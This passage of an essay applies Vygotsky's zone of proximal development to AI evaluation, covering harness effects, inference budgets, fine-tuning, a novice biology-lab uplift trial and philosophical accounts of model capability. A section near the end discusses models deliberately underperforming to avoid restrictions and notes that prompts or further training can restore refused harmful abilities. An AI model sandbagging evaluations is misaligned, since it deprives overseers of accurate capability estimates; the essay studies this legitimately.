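ARC-AGI-3 is an unusual benchmark, and harnesses may matter less on others. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three harnesses, also called scaffolds, on everyday research tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and combining the results. The simplest harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting. A second split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. The third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. Five models each tried 139 questions up to three times with each harness.

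On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best harness than with its worst, excluding runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the gap was 6 points on the harder questions and only 4 on the easier ones. Chance alone will usually produce some gap between the highest and lowest of three scores, so the smallest gaps may mean nothing.

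The simplest harness had different tools from the other two, so some of the differences may come from the tools and not from how the harness organised the work. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which kept the comparison equal but made it less like normal use.

Among the three Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the more structured harnesses on the harder questions. This contradicted Starace's prediction, made before collecting the data, that the most capable models would depend least on the harness, which would have extended Hu and Frank's finding to newer models.

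Starace also cites work by other researchers showing how much a model's score depends on how it is tested. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 per cent with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. A larger comparison of 33 harnesses found that scores changed with the harness but the ranking of the systems stayed fairly stable. A single harness may therefore be enough to show which model is better, but it may not be enough to show whether a model can do a dangerous task.

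### More time and more attempts

A harness also limits how long a model can work. Testers usually set the limit in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and count both what the model reads and what it writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports raising the limit to 50 million tokens on part of its private set of computer security tasks. The models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. A tester who had stopped there would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models.

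AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds three points, the next three points require another 10 million tokens, and the three after that another 20 million. An average run at the full budget cost only about 10 dollars, but testers need to run many tasks several times each. AISI warns that the pattern may not hold outside computer security, and mentions results from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, which suggest it does not hold for all software tasks.

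AISI researchers later tested models on a wider range of subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. The models could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. In half the runs, the researchers told the models only that the answer had been received, and in the other half they told them whether it was right. The researchers also used earlier results from two sets of security tasks.

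Larger budgets helped substantially on security tasks, very hard mathematics problems, expert questions and command-line tasks, but less on the other benchmarks. Submitting repeated answers helped on all five main benchmarks. Feedback on whether an answer was right mattered most for the expert questions and one of the software benchmarks, where it could guide further search.

This feedback makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that can try again after being told its answer is wrong can reach some answers by elimination. A run with feedback also ends at the first correct answer, so a later mistake can't undo it. McFadyen and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from the expert set, which makes elimination harder, and their runs without feedback serve as a comparison. Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the task. A programmer can often run a test to see whether a repair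 works, but nobody can tell a mathematician that a guess about an open problem is right.

Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets. They solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do. This conclusion seems to contradict Hu and Frank's finding that the gap shrinks as models become more capable.

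The two results probably differ because the models were given different kinds of help. Hu and Frank removed obstacles such as an awkward question, which strong models can overcome on their own. Extra time helps only a model that can plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them, and early models could do little of this. AISI notes that many older models soon stopped improving however many tokens they had. There is therefore no general rule about whether better models need less elicitation.

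### Further training

Training changes the model itself, so it is the strongest kind of help in this list and the hardest to interpret. A few training examples may only show a model what form the answer should take. Thousands may teach it something new, and the higher score then describes a different model. Testers still use training, partly because a model may deliberately do worse than it can, and a better prompt or more time may not change that.

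In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) worked with a very small model trained on only 100 million words. It wrote mostly grammatical sentences but was very poor at conversation. Asked what it liked to do in summer, it answered "What's the matter?" and drifted into an argument. The researchers had a much larger model rewrite its replies, then trained the small model to prefer the improved versions.

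The small model's replies became more grammatical and coherent. The researchers also tried having the larger model adapt its language to the small model's level, as parents do with young children, but this added little. Models that had learned from fewer than 100 million words often became unstable during this training and repeated themselves. The experiment was more teaching than elicitation, because there is no evidence that the small model could already hold a conversation.

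Cui and Sachan's training experiment is more informative about the link between help and later learning. They checked which maths problems were hardest for a model to learn, measured by its average error on each one over five rounds of training. The problems it had failed even with examples were the hardest, followed by those it had solved only with examples, then those it had solved alone. This is close to the comparison missing from Vygotsky's use of McCarthy, between tasks a learner manages with help and tasks the learner fails either way.

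The result is weaker than it looks, because the error measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Cui and Sachan chose their examples to make that answer as probable as possible. If the model still could not produce it, the model probably started training with a large error on that problem, which raises the average even if the model learns quickly. How fast the error fell in each group would be better evidence.

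They also used their forecasts to decide the order of training. A model that began with the problems where examples were forecast to help most learned faster than one that saw the problems in random order, and it usually performed better in the end. They did not compare this order with a simpler easy-to-hard order, so the benefit may not be specific to the zone of proximal development.

### A human user

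In most everyday use, it is the user who draws out the model's abilities. An expert can ask a precise question, notice a wrong answer and supply what is missing. A beginner may do none of this, so a model that performs well for professional testers may be of little use to them.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus, with goals but no instructions.

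The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant (p = 0.759). The models had been chosen for their strong results on biology benchmarks.

The trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They later calculated that so few successes gave them only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

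Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without them (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. The group with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

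Participants may have got less help from the models than the models could give, which could explain part of the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Forty per cent of participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture for them to examine. Participants got usable instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers for a task that required choosing genetic sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

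The trial cannot show how much of the gap this explains. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which is hard to convey in text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. A third group, in which beginners did the laboratory work while an expert questioned the model for them, would have helped separate the two explanations. If that group had done much better, the beginners' difficulty would have been in questioning the model. The result is also limited to beginners using the models of 2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

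### How testers now report elicitation

Testing organisations increasingly present their scores as minimums. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Starace reports that METR's main paper on time horizons says elicitation can make a very large difference, and treats the published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time adjusting the harness for two of the models and less on the others, so some of the apparent difference between models could reflect the effort spent on them.

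METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR switched to new testing software and revised its set of tasks. The new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error, which is some evidence that the trend does not depend on one piece of software. METR left out some of the oldest of the original 33 models, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the harness, so a comparison across many years cannot keep test conditions constant.

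AISI's researchers want testers to replace the single score with a curve that shows how performance rises with the budget. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not found the model's limit. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that anyone can repeat, and regard their own results as a lower bound too. They recommend stating the test conditions in full and comparing old and new models at the same budgets. In its earlier report, AISI asked testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and noted that only some did so consistently. ARC Prize now explains both of its harnesses on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and has said it will label every result with the harness used.

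A lower bound of this kind applies to people who can draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the testers. It shows what a determined expert might get from the model, which matters most when the ability is dangerous. It may be far too high for a beginner, and Hong and colleagues argue that testers should interpret results according to how much the intended users know.

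## How far the argument carries over to AI models

Vygotsky's argument combined claims about testing with claims about how children develop, and only the claims about testing apply to AI models unchanged. Testers who report a model's score as a minimum estimate of its ability accept part of his case without needing his theory of child development.

### What holds for any tested system

A test score measures performance under certain conditions. Two children or two language models that score the same alone may score differently with help, and one that fails with one kind of help may succeed with another. These points apply to both children and models because they don't depend on what happens after the test.

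Some AI researchers include the test conditions in their definition of capability. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". This prevents careless claims, but it makes it hard to say that a test underestimated a model. If a model scores 40 per cent under one protocol and 80 per cent under another, it has two capabilities under this definition, with no reason to prefer either.

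*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) looks for a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. A single failure is not enough for a diagnosis, because it might come from an unlucky output, ambiguous wording or a scoring program that misread the answer.

Models with equal scores can differ in ways that a tester can see without helping them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) deals with benchmarks whose scores no longer separate the best models. Transcripts of the models' work still contained information about capability. In some subjects, that information was in the models' reasoning and use of tools. A tester who can read a model's transcripts may therefore learn some of what Vygotsky hoped to learn by helping a child.

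The rest of Vygotsky's argument, about maturing functions, applies only to a learner who is still developing. If a model's weights stay fixed, nothing in it is maturing, so testers need another explanation of what its success with help shows.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

The fullest account is *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin. They imagine a man called Kevin who may be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One right answer could be luck, so he has to succeed reliably. But he might fail in bad light and still have the ability. He might also succeed for the wrong reason, because he has memorised every vase in the test or because the forgeries are in worse condition.

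Harding and Sharadin think AI researchers usually assume that a model can do something if it does so reliably under at least one set of conditions. This definition allows for abilities that poor test conditions hide, but it also counts memorised answers as ability. They therefore add a requirement from the philosophy of human ability, that under some set of conditions the model must reliably succeed when it tries. A model tries to add, in this sense, if addition is the best explanation of its output, whether or not the model wants anything.

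A tester can change the question to check whether a model is trying to answer it. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should become 58 when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that is following an instruction to say 57 to every question will fail the first check. The tester discards answers the model gave without trying and measures how often the rest are right.

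These checks serve the same purpose as the transfer problems that follow a series of graduated hints. Someone testing an AI model can try hundreds of changes, whereas a child would soon get tired.

However, discarding answers can make a model look better than it is. A model might add short numbers correctly but guess when they have more than six digits. Because guesses don't count as attempts, the tester would keep only the easy sums and might conclude that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence is weaker when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Testers should at least report how many answers they discarded and from which questions.

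*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a limit on computation, without using the idea of trying. Tasks the model almost never solves are out of reach, and tasks it solves with a probability above a chosen threshold count as capabilities. The paper treats the tasks in between, which the model solves occasionally, as the frontier of its learning.

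The right threshold for a model's success rate depends on the user. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of a hundred has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred independent attempts. That may be enough for someone who can recognise the right answer, for instance by running a program, but not for someone who has to trust the first answer.

### Competence and performance

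These accounts rest on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, what a person is able to do, and performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, to avoid assuming that models have human-like knowledge. They complain that when a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it is really competent, but when it fails, they seldom ask whether something interfered with its performance.

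One possible obstacle is a test demand unrelated to the ability being measured, as when Hu and Frank asked models to judge grammar explicitly. Another is a limit on computation, which more reasoning may overcome. Other processes inside the model can also interfere. Researchers looked inside a model trained on a simple kind of arithmetic, which an examiner cannot do with a child, and found that it had already formed a general method but that memorised answers kept its score low until later in training.

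People often get help that models do not. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Harding and Sharadin conclude that testing every model under identical conditions is not necessarily fair, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. They would compare models by testing each under the conditions in which it does best. ARC Prize instead defends a standard harness, which may be good enough for ranking models.

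The distinction between actual and potential ability can become an excuse, since someone defending a model could blame any failure on the test conditions. Feuerstein's belief that everyone is modifiable had the same weakness. Anyone who claims that a model has a hidden competence should say which conditions would reveal it and then test the model under them.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) criticises researchers' habit of ignoring people's slips while counting every error by a model. The opposite mistake is to see human abilities in a model's output too readily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency as deeply ingrained, even among researchers.

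Competence in this sense is something a model already has, so help that reveals it shows what Vygotsky called the child's "yesterday", meaning development already completed. Most elicitation is therefore closer to altering the test conditions, as Carlson and Wiedl did, than to measuring a zone of proximal development.

### A model with no tomorrow

Vygotsky expected a child to do alone tomorrow what the child does with help today. But if a model with fixed weights solves a problem only after seeing two worked examples, it will be no better at solving that problem without them the next day. Knowing that the examples help is still useful, because the model will probably succeed again when someone gives it similar ones.

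The forecast changes if the model is part of a larger system. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the text a model is currently reading to working memory, and its weights to long-term knowledge that only training can change. A harness can add notes that last from one session to the next. A model that needed help today with an unfamiliar program could write down what it learned and use the notes tomorrow without a helper. The system would then have developed in a limited way, even though the model's weights had not changed.

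Developers can also train the model further. Cui and Sachan found some evidence that a model then learns more easily the problems it could already solve when given examples. Such a forecast makes sense for a model that someone intends to train, much as Vygotsky's forecast assumed that the child would keep being taught.

### Training that creates an ability

When a model improves after training, it is hard to tell how much of the ability it had before. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained version as a new model, because a little extra training does not differ in kind from a lot. They still accept training as indirect evidence about the original model. If very little computation brings out an ability, the original probably had it already. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to draw out by the amount of computation needed.

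No obvious line separates training that only shows a model how to present its answers from training that teaches it to solve the problems. Schools face a similar difficulty when a pupil does much better after a week's revision, but a term of lessons clearly counts as teaching rather than as part of the test.

### Help that stays in place

A teacher helps a child in the hope that the help will become unnecessary, but a harness can stay for as long as people use the model. There may therefore be little reason to ask how the model would do without it, just as an examiner testing a short-sighted child's actual level of development lets the child wear glasses.

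The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook someone reliably consults can count as part of that person's thinking. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the idea to harnesses, pointing out that a model combined with a harness may have an ability the model lacks alone. In their example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, models coordinated badly until researchers added steps for explicit reasoning and checking.

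Harding and Sharadin normally count the harness among the conditions of the test, but they suggest treating it as part of the model if every test uses the same one. By this rule, if a product always comes with its harness, its score with the harness shows its actual level, even though it looks like an assisted score. Vygotsky's distinction between the two levels then depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system. Reports should therefore name the whole system, especially when a person supplies part of the help.

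### Two models that both score 40 per cent

Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 computer security problems alone. A tester then gives both the same harness, which runs the programs they write and shows them any errors. Model A now solves 45 problems and Model B solves 80.

| Problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved both alone and with the harness | 30 | 38 |
| Solved only alone | 10 | 2 |
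| Solved only with the harness | 15 | 42 |
| Not solved either way | 45 | 18 |

Reading the results as a school would means asking what to teach each model next. For Model B, a natural place to start is the 42 problems it solved only with the harness, because it can already produce good solutions to them for training. Model A may not be able to interpret the error messages, so its developer might first teach it to read them, or try a different kind of help. These conclusions are useful only if someone is going to train the models, since without training Model B will still solve about 40 problems alone next year.

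A reader concerned with safety wants to know the most a user could get from each model. If users can obtain the harness, Model B's unaided score hardly matters, and 80 is a minimum because the model might score higher with other help. Model A's 45 is also a minimum, because a user who tried every problem both with and without the harness could have solved 55, and a harness that suited Model A better might have raised its score much further.

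If the developer restricts any model that can solve 60 of these problems, Model B has passed the limit, but the test has not shown that Model A is below it. Before treating Model A as less dangerous, the tester should try several other kinds of help, preferably with people who are good at drawing out a model's abilities.

The readers would also disagree about help that revealed too much of the solution. If the harness had contained solutions to very similar problems, Model B might have copied them, and a school-style reader would have learned little about what it understood. A safety-style reader would still worry if users could get the same solutions.

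Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might use a model to create malicious software that the model could not create alone. A user can also fail to get help that the model could have given, as may have happened in the laboratory trial with beginners. Neither model's score with the harness shows what a particular user would achieve.

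### A model that does not try

Examiners generally assume that a child is trying. A child may be bored or anxious, but a friendly adult can often help. A model may score badly because its training discouraged it from certain tasks, or perhaps because a low score would serve some goal, such as avoiding restrictions. *Steerability* warns against inferring a hidden intention from outputs that look deceptive. A tester can still suspect that the score is too low without deciding on the cause.

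Developers often train models towards the answers that people prefer, which makes harmful answers much rarer. According to Harding and Sharadin, this training mostly changes how often a model tries a harmful task and leaves the underlying ability intact, since a clever prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Their method discards refusals because they are not attempts, so a refusal does not count as evidence of inability.

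Wrong answers that look like honest attempts are harder to deal with. Suppose a model always gives the correct sum plus one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34, 59 to 24 + 34, and still 58 when the tester rewords the first question. It passes both checks for trying to add but is wrong every time, so a tester who applied the method mechanically would conclude that it cannot add, even though the regular error shows that it can. Hidden ability would be much harder to detect in a model that failed only some hard problems, at a believable rate. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not be enough to show what a model is trying to do, and that testers may need to examine its internal workings.

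The paper also considers a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, but the paper's definition might imply that it had not, because it would presumably succeed if it tried. A safety tester would want to know whether users could train the model themselves, because if they could, even perfect resistance to prompts would not be enough.

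### How AI authors use the zone

Among AI researchers, Cui and Sachan come closest to Vygotsky's proposal about testing, because they record what each model solves alone and what it solves with help. Others use the zone of proximal development to decide how to train a model. Their methods are closer to his ideas about teaching, since the help eventually stops and the learner has to manage without it.

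Many of these methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the attempts that did better than average more likely. If the model makes eight attempts and all of them fail, none is better than average, so it learns nothing from the problem. If one succeeds, that attempt is above the average success rate of one in eight, and training makes it more likely. A hint that produces even one success can therefore make a hard problem useful for training.

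*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training small models on images and text, with a name borrowed from Vygotsky. When a small model gets a question right in fewer than half of its attempts, the training program can present the question again in two ways. One prompt includes a correct solution from a larger model and a wrong one from the small model, without indicating which is which. The other lists the small model's wrong answers and identifies them as wrong. The program may also repeat the original question in later rounds until the small model gets it right at least half the time or newer questions push it out of the queue.

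Lee and colleagues then tested the models without this help. The smallest model's average score on 16 image benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 50.3 per cent. The average was 45.5 per cent after reinforcement learning that repeated hard questions without the special prompts.

This model can keep learning, so it has a "tomorrow" in Vygotsky's sense, but the higher average does not confirm his forecast. Testing the forecast requires comparing questions the model could solve with help to those it would fail even with help. The method selects questions that the model usually fails alone, without separating these two groups.

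*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) also distinguishes problems a model can solve alone from those it can solve with guidance, but the model can write the hints itself, so Vygotsky's more capable partner is missing. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turns hard problems into variants that a model can learn from. This may work well, but success on a variant does not place the original problem in Vygotsky's zone, because the model was given a different task rather than help with the original. *Level Up* (2026) cites the zone as inspiration for judging difficulty relative to the learner, in mathematics and chess, but borrows only the general idea of matching problems to a learner.

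*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a model guiding a person's learning. The model might detect that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, and design puzzles to teach a concept that human players had not discovered. Vygotsky's forecast could apply here because the learner is a developing person. Someone would still have to check whether the player could solve such puzzles with the model's help and later without it.

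The most ambitious use of Vygotsky, in *LLMs and the ZPD* (Wallis, 2026), concerns language development and has little to do with testing. Wallis starts from Vygotsky's view that thought and speech develop separately in infancy and later combine. In his example, a toddler wakes up and makes a sound like "duck". She may only associate the sound with a pleasant experience, but her grandfather takes it as a request and brings her to the pond. She learns that the sound leads to ducks, and only later that it refers to them. For Wallis, the zone of proximal development is this kind of interaction, in which an adult teaches a child to think with symbols by treating the child's sounds as meaningful.

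Wallis believes language models are still at the earlier stage. He thinks a model can play chess by continuing a familiar sequence of moves, without any idea of the pieces, and would have to be taught to think with symbols. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) makes a similar argument about a child who learns to predict what a bricklayer will want next without thinking about bricks or other minds.

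Wallis draws on a real part of Vygotsky's theory, the idea that people first do together what they later do alone. But he doesn't compare performance with and without help, so his use of the zone gives a tester nothing to measure. There is also evidence against his account of the models. Van Duijn and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers found a representation of the game board inside a model and changed the model's moves by editing that representation. The experiments cover only narrow tasks, but their results are hard to explain if a model merely continues sequences of moves.
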